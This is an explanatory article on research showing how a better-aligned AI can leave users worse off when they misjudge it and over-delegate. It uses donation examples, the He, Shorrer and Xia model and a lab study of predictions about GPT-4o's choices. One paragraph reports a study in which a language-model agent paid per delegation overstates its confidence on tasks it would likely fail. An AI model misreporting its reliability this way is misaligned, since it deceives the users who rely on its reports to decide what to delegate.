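# How a better-aligned AI can leave some users worse off through misjudged delegation

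## What it means for a better AI to make a user worse off

An AI system can improve while some of its users get worse results. This can happen when users misjudge the system and so give it tasks they would have done better themselves, or check its work too little. Economists and computer scientists have modeled the effect formally, and other researchers have looked for it in laboratories and workplaces.

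Suppose a donor gets three letters each month asking for money, from her town's food bank, a flood appeal and a small medical charity abroad. Her AI assistant can read a charity's accounts and decide how much to give. It handles the food bank well, so she leaves that letter to it, but she thinks it isn't good enough for the other two and decides those herself. Then the provider releases a new version, whose choices come closer to her wishes on all three letters. She overrates it, as she overrated the old one, and now lets it decide everything. On the flood appeal and the medical charity, the new version still chooses less well than she did, so her giving serves her aims less well than it did before the update. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) derives the same outcome from an economic model and also uses a donation request as an illustration.

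### The terms

*Delegation* means letting the AI's choice or answer stand instead of making one's own. A user who only glances over the AI's work has delegated in part. The donor delegates some letters and keeps others, which is usually sensible. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proves that a user should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if the AI's values nearly match her own. For particular kinds of decision, an AI with somewhat different values can still be worth using if it knows more or can do more, just as people employ financial advisers despite disliking their fees.

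*Alignment* is how close the AI's choice for a user comes to the one that best fits that user's own preferences. *Accuracy* is how often the AI is right on questions that have a correct answer. Deciding how much to give to a flood appeal is a question of alignment, since no sum is correct for everybody, while checking whether the charity filed its accounts last year is a question of accuracy. A *misperception* is a false belief about what the AI will do or how often it is right.

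*Welfare* is what the user actually gets, judged by her own preferences, minus her effort. Effort counts because a user can sensibly accept worse results for less work. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) gives a rule for when to delegate. Suppose a finished task is worth r to the user, and she is certain to complete it if she puts in effort e. The AI charges a fee c < e and succeeds with probability p. Doing the task herself yields r − e and delegating it yields pr − c, so she should delegate whenever p > 1 − (e − c)/r. If r = 10, e = 4 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.7, so an AI that fails on one task in four is worth using.

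Results and welfare can even move in opposite directions. In an example from *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), a worker succeeds on 75% of tasks and the AI on 65%. Success adds 8 to her welfare, failure subtracts 6, and the effort of doing a task herself subtracts 2.5. She gets 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5 = 2.0 by working and 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1 by delegating without checking the AI's work, so delegating leaves her better off even though more of her tasks fail.

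The word "actually" also matters, because a donor who wrongly believes that the AI serves her well will report that she has gained. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, which studies how people respond to information, shows that information can never leave a person worse off than having none if an analyst scores each choice by the belief she held when she made it. This is because she departs from her default only when she expects to do better. Harm of this kind shows up only when the analyst scores her choices by the true odds.

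### Splitting the change in two

Write u(x) for what the user gets from handling case x herself and v(x) for what she gets if the AI handles it, both net of effort, fees and checking. If she delegates the set of cases D, her welfare is

W(D, v) = sum of v(x) over the cases in D + sum of u(x) over the cases outside D.

An update replaces the old AI, v₀, with a new one, v₁, and the user may move from the old set D₀ to a new set D₁. The change in her welfare is then the sum of two effects:

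- direct effect = W(D₀, v₁) − W(D₀, v₀), with the same cases delegated to the new AI
- delegation effect = W(D₁, v₁) − W(D₀, v₁), with the new AI throughout and a different set of cases

The new AI is an *improvement in every case* if it is at least as good as the old one on each case. The direct effect is then a sum of differences, v₁(x) − v₀(x), over the cases the user already delegated, and it cannot be negative because none of the differences is. He and colleagues therefore conclude that a user with any fixed rule for delegating, even an irrational one, never loses from such an improvement.

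The delegation effect has one term for each case the user newly hands to the AI or takes back. A case she hands over contributes v₁(x) − u(x), and a case she takes back contributes u(x) − v₁(x). If she knows both values and chooses the better one, she moves a case only when the move doesn't lower its value, so again no term is negative. So if the AI improves in every case and she still ends up worse off, she must have moved at least one case to whichever of them does worse on it, and within this argument only a false belief would make her do that.

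Here are the donor's three letters, with points for how well each donation serves her aims after she has subtracted her effort.

| Letter | Donor herself | Old AI | Her estimate of the old AI | New AI (version A) | Her estimate of version A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food bank | 6 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Flood appeal | 6 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Medical charity | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

Before the update, she delegates only the food bank letter and gets 9 + 6 + 6 = 21. If she had still delegated only that letter after the update, version A would have given her 22, a direct effect of +1. Instead she delegates all three letters, expects 25 and gets 10 + 4 + 3 = 17. The delegation effect is −5, so she ends up 4 worse off than before the update.

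She overrates the AI by four points on the flood appeal and the medical charity both before and after the update. Before the update, the error was harmless because her estimate of 5 was below her own score of 6, so she kept the letters, as a well-informed donor would have. The update raised her estimate above 6.

This also explains how a tiny improvement in the AI can do a lot of damage. A well-informed donor would delegate the flood appeal once the AI's true value there reached 6, and she would lose nothing by switching at that point. A donor who overrates the AI by four points switches when its true value passes 2, and immediately loses four points. Further improvement shrinks the loss to zero at 6, and above 6 she gains. *Over-delegation* means delegating cases that a correctly informed user would keep. On this letter, it hurts her only while the AI's true value is between 2 and 6.

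Farhi and Gabaix make a similar split in *Optimal Taxation with Behavioral Agents*. They separate what a price change costs a consumer on her existing purchases from what she gains or loses by buying differently. When the price change is small, the second effect is negligible for a consumer who chooses well, but not for one who chooses badly. In their example, a man who smokes a pack a day ignores $10.50 of the future health cost of each pack. A price rise of one dollar costs him a dollar a day, but it also makes him smoke 0.14 packs less, which is worth $1.47 to him, so he ends up 47 cents better off. The higher price helps the smoker for much the same reason that a better AI hurts the donor.

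The number of cases a user delegates is a poor guide to how much she loses. With version A, the best plan is to delegate only the food bank letter, for 22 points. A donor who delegated only the flood appeal would also delegate one letter in three, but would get only 16. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of loss in cases where the person and the AI disagree. They call the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom "reliance loss", and the loss from following it on the wrong cases "discrimination loss". This donor's six-point loss is discrimination loss because she delegated the right number of letters but chose the wrong one.

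### Worse than with the old AI, or worse than with none

Without any AI, the donor would get 18, so her 17 with version A is less than she would get with either the old AI or none. A user can also be worse off by only one of these comparisons. If she had delegated only the food bank and the flood appeal, she would have got 20, which is less than she got with the old AI but more than she would get alone. A neighbour with the same values who had always delegated all three letters would go from 11 to 17 with the update, but would still do better with no AI.

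The direct effect is zero when the comparison is with having no AI, because the user starts with nothing delegated. Any loss must then come from the delegation effect, which cannot be negative for a user who knows the truth and chooses best. Huang and colleagues likewise observe that the AI only adds to what their worker can do, and that she can always ignore it. So a user who ends up worse off than with no AI has made a mistake, however good or bad the AI is.

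A user who knows how good the AI is can still misjudge how much to rely on it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a user who ignores the overlap between the AI's information and her own, and so counts the same evidence twice. When the overlap is below one half, the AI still helps her. Above one half, a weak AI leaves her worse off than no AI, and the greater the overlap, the stronger the AI has to be to help her.

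Whitmeyer gives an example in which each comparison fails separately. A person can decline a bet and get 0, or take it and either win 20 or lose 30, so she needs a 60% chance of winning to accept. She starts at 50%. If a piece of news justifies 56% and she overreacts to 62.5%, she takes a bet that loses about 1.9 on average, and she would have been better off hearing nothing. If she instead underreacts, moving only half as far as she should, a coarse signal that justifies either 0% or 75% still leads her to accept at the right moments, and she averages 5. With a finer signal that justifies 0%, 62.5% or 87.5%, she wrongly declines at the middle value, and her average drops to about 4.6. The finer signal leaves her worse off than the coarse one, but still well above the 0 she would get with no information. Similarly, an AI user who trusts a good system too little forgoes gains but does no worse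 than she could alone.

### When the improvement holds only on average

Many improvements are *improvements on average*, meaning the new system is better overall but worse on some cases. A model update, for example, can give more right answers in total but make some new errors. The direct effect can then make a user worse off. Versions B and C in the next table have the same total as version A, 17 points against the old AI's 11, so an average score would rank all three equally.

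| Letter | Donor herself | Old AI | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food bank | 6 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| Flood appeal | 6 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Medical charity | 6 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 18 | 11 | 17 | 17 |

With version B, the donor who goes on delegating only the food bank letter gets 7 + 6 + 6 = 19, two points less than before. This is now the best she can do, so if she knows all the numbers in the table, she has made no mistake. The new AI is worse on the one letter where the old AI was useful to her, and it improves on letters where she is still the better judge. She is worse off because the provider withdrew the old version. If she could keep using it for the food bank letter, she would still get 21.

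Version C is different because correct beliefs would prevent the loss. If the donor keeps delegating the food bank letter out of habit, she gets 1 + 6 + 6 = 13, far below the no-AI level. If she were well informed, she would write that letter herself and delegate the other two, for 6 + 8 + 8 = 22. The direct effect would still be −8, but the delegation effect would be +9. A false belief can therefore harm a user by stopping her from changing what she delegates, as well as by leading her to change it.

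An average also depends on which cases go into it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares an AI to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 20% of the way on short spans and 80% on long ones, so she experiences an average of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If she tolerates at most 6 metres and cannot tell the spans apart, she is right to stay off, although the engineer's figure suggests the bridge is safe. If she can see the pylons, she can use the short spans and avoid the long ones. Correct beliefs about the average are less useful than correct beliefs about the case at hand. The step about the delegation effect still holds when a user cannot tell cases apart, but only in expectation. A user with correct odds will not expect to lose by a change she chooses to make, though she may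 be unlucky.

### Where the argument stops

The accounting applies when one person makes the decision and bears the result, and the AI does not adapt to her. Without these conditions, a user can end up worse off even if she has no false beliefs about the AI.

Often someone other than the user bears part of the result. Delegating raised the payoff of Huang and colleagues' worker from 2.0 to 3.1. Her institution values success at 14 and failure at −12 and subtracts only 30% of her effort, so its payoff from the same decision falls from 6.75 to 4.9. Conversely, Qi and Wang (2026) find in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* that a worker who underrates the AI can raise her firm's profit, because the firm wanted the extra effort she puts in. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) discusses a model in which accurate AI improves each decision but erodes the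 general knowledge that everybody draws on, and past some level of accuracy the erosion outweighs the gain.

The accounting also holds u(x) fixed, which assumes that the AI doesn't change the user's own abilities. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), people choose their effort well for the skill they have, but better assistance can shift them towards the low-skill state over time, and under some conditions welfare falls as the AI improves. An AI can also change the options the user chooses from. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a driver who ranks three routes but confuses her favourite with the runner-up one time in ten. If a navigation app offers her the favourite and the worst route, she always picks the favourite. A better-aligned app that shared her ranking would offer the top two, and because she sometimes confuses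 them, she would pick her favourite only 90% of the time.

Finally, v(x) may depend on what the AI stands to gain. Arghal and colleagues had a language model act as an agent that earns a fee whenever the user delegates, and gave it its true chance of success on each task. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. By their calculation, this exaggeration destroys 68% of the gains from delegation. A user who allows for it can recover less than a third of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs to tell which tasks are worth delegating.

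## Delegating to an assistant whose bias is underestimated

The example of the three letters took the donor's estimates of the AI as given. The model in He et al. has a user who forms such estimates by a somewhat wrong rule and then chooses as well as she can. The model has few parts, so it is easy to see which false belief harms the user and when.

### Three ways to answer a request

Suppose a charity asks a donor for money. The right amount depends on how generous she is and how effective the charity is, but she knows only how generous she is. Let 0 stand for an ordinary gift of $50 and let one unit be $10, so that 1 means $60 and −1 means $40.

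He and colleagues write ω (omega) for the unseen part of the problem, here the charity's effectiveness. It varies across requests, with average 0 and variance σ². The user's *type*, θ (theta), is the difference between her preferences and the average person's. Her best action is ω + θ, and if she takes action a, she loses (a − ω − θ)². Because the error is squared, her loss from missing the best gift by $20 is four times her loss from missing it by $10.

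She has three options:

- She can take a default action without looking into the charity. Her best guess is then θ, and her expected loss is σ².
- She can pay an attention cost c to learn about ω, for instance by spending an evening on the charity's accounts. If she learns ω exactly, she acts perfectly and loses only c.
- She can delegate, which is free. The AI sees ω and chooses ω + b(ω), whoever the user is.

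The AI's *bias*, b(ω), is the difference between its choice and the one that would suit the average person in that problem. The user knows her type and her attention cost before she decides whether to delegate. She can't delegate after doing the research.

Two numbers describe the errors in her beliefs. The first, r, is the share of the AI's bias that she foresees. The second, ρ (rho), is the share of her own type that she wrongly expects the AI to take on. She therefore believes that the AI will choose ω + r·b(ω) + ρ·θ, which is correct if r = 1 and ρ = 0. If r is below 1, she expects the AI's choices to be closer to the average human choice than they are, which is called *anthropomorphic projection*. If ρ is above 0, she expects them to be closer to her own choices than they are, which is called *self-projection*.

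Suppose an AI always gives $20 more than the average person would want, and a donor wants to give $10 more than average. If r and ρ are both 0.5, she expects the AI to give $15 more than average, which is $5 more than she wants. It actually gives $10 more than she wants.

### The condition for delegating

The error she expects from the AI is r·b − (1 − ρ)·θ. Squaring this and averaging over all problems (E stands for the average) gives the loss she expects from delegating:

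r²E[b²] + (1 − ρ)²θ² − 2(1 − ρ)rθE[b]

The last term matters when the AI leans in one direction, since an AI that always gives too much suits a generous donor better than a thrifty one. If the AI's errors cancel out across problems, E[b] is 0 and the term disappears. Proposition 1 covers this case. With exact learning, she delegates when

r²E[b²] + (1 − ρ)²θ² < min{σ², c}

The right-hand side is the smaller of the losses from her two alternatives. If her research leaves her with a noisy signal, she must add the remaining variance to c. For a signal whose error has variance s², the remaining variance is s²σ²/(s² + σ²). When s² and σ² are both 1, this is 0.5, so an evening with the accounts is worthwhile only if c is below 0.5.

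The true loss from delegating is E[b²] + θ². Both misperceptions make the AI look better than it is, and squaring magnifies the error. For example, a user with r = 0.5 expects half the actual bias but only a quarter of the loss it causes.

To isolate the effect of r, Proposition 2 covers the case where everybody has the same preferences (θ = 0) and the research is exact. The result then depends largely on whether the AI's mean squared bias is larger or smaller than σ², the loss from the default action.

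If E[b²] exceeds σ², a correctly informed user never delegates. A user who underestimates the bias also never delegates as long as r is above σ/√E[b²], so her mistake does no harm in that range. Below that value, she delegates whenever the research cost c exceeds r²E[b²]. Delegation then replaces the default action when c is high, and research she should have done when c is moderate. The smaller r is, the more often she over-delegates.

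If the bias is the smaller of the two, even a correctly informed user delegates when c is above E[b²]. A user who underestimates the bias (r < 1) delegates as soon as c is above r²E[b²]. When c is between these two thresholds, she delegates decisions that she should have looked into herself.

### A small improvement that nearly triples the loss

A better-aligned AI can therefore leave a user worse off. He et al. show this in their Example 1 by comparing two AIs, one with a bias just above σ/r and the other just below it. For a numerical version, let σ² = 1 and r = 0.5, and let c be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. The bias is the same in every problem, and θ is still 0.

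Without any AI, the user does her own research when c is below 1, which is half the time, at an average cost of 0.5. The other half of the time she takes the default action and loses 1. Her expected loss is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75.

If her AI instead has b = 2.1, she expects to lose (0.5 × 2.1)² = 1.10 by delegating. That is more than her expected loss of 0.75 from the default action, so she ignores the AI and takes the default.

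An update then lowers the bias to 1.9. Her estimate of the loss from delegating drops to (0.5 × 1.9)² = 0.90, and she delegates whenever c is above that. She does so about 55% of the time and actually loses 1.9² = 3.61 each time. The other 45% of the time, she does the research herself and loses an average of 0.45. Her expected loss is 0.45 × 0.45 + 0.55 × 3.61, which comes to 2.18 with unrounded inputs.

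The default gift is typically off from the best one by $10. The old AI's choice was off by $21, but she thought it was off by $10.50. The new AI's choice is off by $19, and she thinks it is off by $9.50. Her estimate of the AI's error is now below the default's $10, even though the actual error is still above it.

| AI's bias b | True loss when she delegates | Her estimate of that loss | Share of decisions she delegates | Her expected loss | Expected loss of a correctly informed user |
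|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 4.41 | 1.10 | 0% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.9 | 3.61 | 0.90 | 55% | 2.18 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.56 | 72% | 1.70 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 88% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 90% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 97% | 0.24 | 0.23 |

She delegated nothing to the old AI, so the direct effect of the update is zero and the whole increase of 1.43 is a delegation effect. About 1.31 of it comes from occasions when she would otherwise have taken the default action. The other 0.13 comes from costs between 0.90 and 1, where she has given up her own research.

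Once b falls below the threshold of 2, every further reduction in b helps her, even though she delegates more and more. Her expected loss is then b² − 7b⁴/64. It returns to 0.75, her expected loss with no AI, only when b reaches about 0.91, so she would be better off without the AI when b is between 0.91 and 2.

However small the improvement, the loss at the threshold equals the probability that c exceeds σ² multiplied by σ²(1/r² − 1), which here is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A user with r = 0.9 would start delegating at b = 1.11, and her expected loss would jump by only 0.12. With r = 0.25, the jump would come at b = 4 and would be 7.5. The point of recovery changes little with r. It is 0.99 for the first user and 0.88 for the second.

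So a given update doesn't necessarily hurt the users with the worst misperception. When the bias falls from 2.1 to 1.9, the user with r = 0.25 is already delegating, and her expected loss falls from 3.82 to 3.22, though she is worse off than the user with r = 0.5 both before and after the update.

The steady recovery after the jump depends on attention costs being evenly spread. Suppose instead that c is always close to 0.5, so that without an AI the user does her own research every time. With r = 0.5, her estimate of the AI's loss falls below 0.5 when b falls below 1.41. She then delegates every decision and loses 2 each time instead of 0.5. The more similar the costs are, the more decisions she hands to the AI at once.

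### Who is safe from this

A correctly informed user starts delegating at b = 1, when the AI becomes as good as the default action. Her expected loss never rises as the AI improves (last column of the table).

For a user with a fixed rule, the update has only a direct effect. Suppose she delegates whenever c is above 1, whatever she hears about the AI. When the AI's bias is 2.1, her expected loss is 2.455. When the bias falls to 1.9, her expected loss falls to 2.055, still far more than the 0.75 she would expect if she ignored the AI.

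Better alignment doesn't leave users who overestimate the AI's bias worse off either. He et al. only consider values of r up to 1, but their algebra also works for these users. With r = 1.25, a user doesn't delegate until b falls to 0.8, although the AI is already better than the default action at higher values of b. When she starts delegating, her expected loss drops at once from 0.75 to 0.57.

Huang and colleagues find the same asymmetry when the false belief concerns the AI's accuracy. Workers who overestimate its success rate over-delegate more, which widens the range of cases where quality falls. Those who underestimate it engage in less of this harmful over-delegation but also forgo some of the benefit. Whitmeyer notes that, for anyone who overreacts to information, there are decisions in which the harm is arbitrarily large. In He and colleagues' model, the jump also grows without limit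 as r approaches 0.

### Users with unusual preferences

Up to now, everybody has had the same preferences. In Propositions 3 and 4, preferences differ and the AI has no bias, so it always does what would suit the average person. The user then differs from the AI only in her type. Her actual loss from delegating is θ², but if she projects her own preferences onto the AI, she believes the loss is (1 − ρ)²θ².

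This is the earlier calculation with θ in place of b and 1 − ρ in place of r, so the table also applies for ρ = 0.5 if its rows are users of one AI instead of versions of an AI. A user of type 1.9 has an expected loss of 2.18, while a user of type 2.1, whose wishes are further from what the AI will do, has an expected loss of 0.75. The second user loses less because she notices that the AI doesn't suit her, while the first thinks it just about does.

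In general, by Proposition 3, a user who self-projects delegates too often if her type is less than σ from the average, where a correctly informed user would also delegate sometimes. Between σ and σ/(1 − ρ), she sometimes delegates although a correctly informed user never would. Beyond σ/(1 − ρ), she never delegates, so her false belief is harmless. By Proposition 4, welfare never rises with distance from the average among correctly informed users, but among users who self-project it jumps up at σ/(1 − ρ). In the example, this happens at type 2, where the expected loss falls from 2.25 to 0.75.

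*Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) offers a useful comparison because it assumes users know exactly how the AI behaves. A user can accept the AI's standard output, put effort into explaining what she wants, or do the task alone, which takes a fixed amount of effort. People with common tastes accept the standard output, people with less common tastes explain what they want, and people with the most unusual tastes may work alone. A more unusual user never does better than a less unusual one. The users whose output differs most from their taste are those in the middle, whose tastes are just common enough that they accept the standard output. They do so knowingly, to save effort, and none of them end up worse off than if they had worked alone.

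### One update, different users

Propositions 3 and 4 compare different users of the same AI. Working out how one update affects different users requires a calculation that includes both bias and self-projection. The following illustration does this using Proposition 1, with numbers that are not from He and colleagues.

Let σ² = 1, let c again be uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, and let the AI's errors average zero. Users correctly predict the size of these errors, so r = 1, but they self-project with ρ = 0.5. Suppose an update reduces the AI's mean squared bias from 0.5 to 0.4.

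A user of type 0 has nothing to project, so her beliefs are correct. She used to delegate when c was above 0.5 and now does so when it is above 0.4, and she gains from the change.

A user of type 1.5 used to expect a loss of 0.5 + 0.25 × 2.25 = 1.06 from delegating, so she never did it. Now she expects a loss of 0.4 + 0.5625 = 0.96, so she delegates whenever c is above 0.96. Her true loss when she delegates is 0.4 + 2.25 = 2.65. When c is above 1, she would have lost only 1 by taking the default action.

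| User's type | Expected loss before the update | Expected loss after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 1.3 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The user of type 1 would be better off without the AI, at 0.75, but she was already over-delegating before the update and gains a little from it. The user of type 2 has such unusual preferences that she keeps every decision in both periods. The user of type 1.3 suffers a small loss of a kind that didn't occur in Example 1. She was already delegating some decisions, and the better AI helps her with those, but she also delegates more decisions than before and loses slightly more on the additional ones than she gains on the rest.

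If types follow a normal distribution with variance 1, about 79% of users gain from this update, 12% are unaffected and 9% lose. Most of the losses fall on the 3.6% of users whose types lie between 1.41 and 1.55 from the mean in either direction, because they go from never delegating to delegating about half the time. Their losses cancel roughly two thirds of the net gain to everyone closer to the mean. Average welfare still rises slightly, so a provider who looked only at average welfare would miss these losses.

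Whatever users believe about the AI, an update that moves it closer to the average person can move it further from an unusual one. Suppose the AI's error is +0.71 on half the problems and −0.71 on the other half, and the update shrinks it to 0.63 in either direction. For the user of type 0, this is an improvement on every problem. For the user of type 1.5, the loss from delegating falls from 4.87 to 4.55 where the AI errs downwards, but rises from 0.63 to 0.75 where it errs upwards, because the larger error had put the AI closer to her. For her, the update is an improvement only on average. This effect doesn't hurt her here, since she wasn't delegating before the update, but it could hurt an unusual user who had been delegating only the problems where the AI erred towards them.

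### Which assumptions the result needs

In the model, a user foresees a fixed proportion of the AI's bias, and the proportion stays the same after the update. The same problem can arise without a fixed proportion, as it did for the donor with the three letters, who overrated the AI by a fixed four points. The result requires that the user's estimate of the AI follow its real quality and still be too favourable when it crosses the value of her next-best option.

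A rise in r with the update can remove the harm, but the rise needed depends on how much the bias falls. At b = 1.9, the user delegates only if r is below 0.53, so a slight increase from 0.5 would prevent the harm. If the update instead took the bias from 2.1 to 1.2, she would delegate at any r below 0.83. Her expected loss would then rise from 0.75 to 0.99 even if her r rose from 0.5 to 0.8. Example 1 makes the effect look more fragile than it is because its two AIs are so close to the threshold.

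It is less certain that people's beliefs follow the AI at all. He and colleagues measured r for four AI models from 2024 and found values from about 0.03 to 0.94, depending on the model and the problem. Their subjects made a single set of predictions without knowing which model they were predicting, so the spread comes from differences between the models, not differences in belief. If people applied one fixed picture of "AI" to every version, an update wouldn't change what they delegate, and by the argument about fixed rules it couldn't hurt them. In the theoretical model, an update harms only users who hear that the new version is better and act on it.

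To delegate, she must also be fairly confident in her estimate of the bias. At b = 1.9, she expects a bias of 0.95. If she allowed even a 4% chance that it was really 1.9, the expected loss from delegating would rise above 1 and she would keep her decisions. After the larger improvement to b = 1.2, she would keep them only if she saw at least about a 60% chance that the bias was really 1.2. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study somebody who is unsure whether the AI shares her aims and guards against the worst case by limiting the information it gets and how many people it may choose to treat. A user who confidently underestimates the bias sees no reason for such limits.

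The harm can occur even if delegation isn't free. With a fee of 0.5 per decision, the user in Example 1 would start delegating at b = 1.41 instead of 2, and her expected loss would jump by 0.75 instead of 1.5. The harm would disappear only if the fee reached 1, when nobody would pay it. The harm also occurs when the user's research is noisy, and it is then larger. If her signal were as noisy as the problem itself, she would rely on the default action more often, and the jump at b = 2 would be 2.25 instead of 1.5.

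The lack of feedback affects how long the harm lasts more than whether it occurs. The user expects to lose 0.90 each time she delegates but actually loses 3.61. She would soon stop delegating if she could see the actual loss afterwards, but a donor rarely finds out what the best gift would have been.

Partial feedback can leave a user worse off. For example, a donor wants to give $30 more than average, and her AI gives $9 more. With r and ρ both at 0.5, she expects it to give $19.50 more, which is too far from her wishes, so she makes the decisions herself. If somebody then tells her the AI's true bias, she still projects her own generosity onto it, but she loses the false belief that had partly offset this error. She now expects the AI to give $24 more, which seems close enough for her to delegate 82% of the time. Her expected loss rises from 0.75 to 3.65, although the AI hasn't changed.

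Arghal and colleagues prove something similar for an AI agent that may exaggerate its confidence. Learning how such an agent reports its confidence never hurts a user who correctly judges how common each kind of agent is. If she misjudges this, the same knowledge can leave her worse off than a naive user.

### When the AI adapts to the user

The assumption that the AI chooses the same thing for everybody looks the most out of date. He et al. respond by letting θ stand for the part of the user's preferences that remains after personalisation. The mathematics stays the same, so better personalisation can itself push a user over the threshold.

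Suppose a user of type 3 has an AI with no bias, and ρ is 0.5. She expects a loss of 2.25 from delegating, so she never does it. An update then teaches the AI 40% of what makes her different, leaving a remainder of 1.8. If she also underestimates this remainder by half, she expects a loss of 0.81 and delegates most of her decisions, each with a true loss of 3.24. Her average loss rises from 0.75 to 2.09. This is again an illustration built on the model, and it assumes that self-projection continues after personalisation.

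*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) provides some evidence that people can overestimate how well an AI agent represents them. Participants helped design agents to represent their own opinions. The agents did best on questions where people mostly agreed and the agent's owner was with the majority. Participants couldn't see this pattern because they saw only their own answers and their own agent's, and they tended to agree strongly that the agent represented them well. An agent's answer can easily feel personal even when it would match almost anyone's. The study compares this to the way people find vague, horoscope-like statements uncannily accurate.

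The error that remains after personalisation may also be different in kind from the original one. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, choose between pairs of Facebook pages that a user already followed. With no information about the user, it favoured popular pages. With a profile of the user, it did so less, but its choices covered a narrower range of topics than the user's own. In a second experiment with films, books and podcasts, the personalised agents overcorrected, picking less popular items than the participants did. A user who expects personalisation only to bring the AI's choices closer to her own would not foresee this.

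More recent models still mispredict many of people's choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 American adults to choose between pairs of lotteries and to write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. They then used Claude Opus 4.5 to predict each person's choices in 13 new pairs. With no information about the person, it was right 65% of the time. Providing the written instructions raised this to 71%, and providing the person's earlier choices raised it to 74%. Some of the remaining errors may be due to noise that no AI could predict, since a standard economic model fitted to the same earlier choices was right only 75% of the time.

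Ellis and Huang also let people pick which of the two personalised agents would act for them. Most (82%) picked the one they expected to do at least as well as the other. But among people for whom one agent was better, only 56% picked it, which is statistically no different from chance. People delegated in line with their beliefs about how well an AI knows them, even though those beliefs were almost useless as a guide. The experiment doesn't measure over-delegation, because nobody could choose to keep the decision.

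## A laboratory measurement of how people misjudge an AI's choices

The delegation model doesn't specify how large r and ρ are for real people. He and colleagues estimated both in January 2025 with 300 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies.

### Choosing, then predicting

Each participant first made nine choices that affected her pay, with 1,000 tokens worth a dollar. In one gamble, she could bet any part of 100 tokens on a 35% chance of getting back three times her bet. In another, she could bet any part of 200 tokens on a 50% chance of getting back two and a half times her bet. She was also asked how many tokens in 60 days would be as good to her as 150 tokens in 30 days. Four times she divided tokens between herself and a stranger, who usually received the amount she gave but received double in one version and half in another.

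The last two choices were games with other participants. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each earn more if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. In a guessing game, everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins the prize.

He and colleagues then told participants that an AI chatbot had answered the same questions on behalf of a user, and asked them to predict its average answers. A prediction within 10% of the true average earned 100 tokens, or ten cents. Participants didn't know the chatbot was GPT-4o, but they saw its instructions. These described the user as busy but didn't include her preferences, so GPT-4o made the same choice for everybody.

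### Estimating r and ρ

When participants had 100 tokens to divide, they gave away 27 on average. They predicted that the AI would give 32, and it gave 49. The AI was therefore about 22 tokens more generous than people, and participants foresaw about 4 of the 22, or 20%. This share is the *relative prediction accuracy*, which serves as the estimate of r. If X is the average human choice, P the average prediction and Y the AI's choice, it equals

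|P − X| / (|P − X| + |P − Y|)

With unrounded figures, this is 4.4 / (4.4 + 17.3) = 0.20.

The estimate of ρ comes from comparing participants. For each problem, He and colleagues fitted a line relating participants' predictions of the AI's choice to their own choices. Correct predictions would have produced a flat line, because the AI's choice was the same for every participant. When the problem was how much of 100 tokens to give away, the slope was 0.35. On the fitted line, a participant who gave nothing expected the AI to give 22 tokens, and one who gave 50 expected it to give 40.

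| Problem | People's average choice | Average prediction of the AI's choice | GPT-4o's choice | Estimate of r | Slope (estimate of ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake from 100 tokens | 32 | 36 | 12 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Stake from 200 tokens | 92 | 97 | 123 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Tokens in 60 days worth 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Gift from 100 tokens | 27 | 32 | 49 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
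| Gift from 300 tokens | 80 | 90 | 143 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Gift from 100 tokens, doubled | 29 | 33 | 64 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Gift from 100 tokens, halved | 28 | 30 | 39 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma (%) | 57 | 51 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Guess in the guessing game | 51 | 49 | 24 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

The estimates of r range from 0.08 to 0.20, well below the 0.5 used in most of the earlier numerical examples. In the delegation model, a user with r = 0.15 expects only about 2% of the loss that the AI's bias causes.

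In the first row, people staked 32 tokens and GPT-4o staked 12, but participants predicted that GPT-4o would stake 36. They expected the AI to be bolder than people, when it was more cautious. Because the formula uses distances, it can't go below zero, and it gives 0.15, as if participants had foreseen part of the difference. Taking direction into account gives −0.22, which the model doesn't allow. In the other eight problems, the average prediction lies between the human choice and the AI's.

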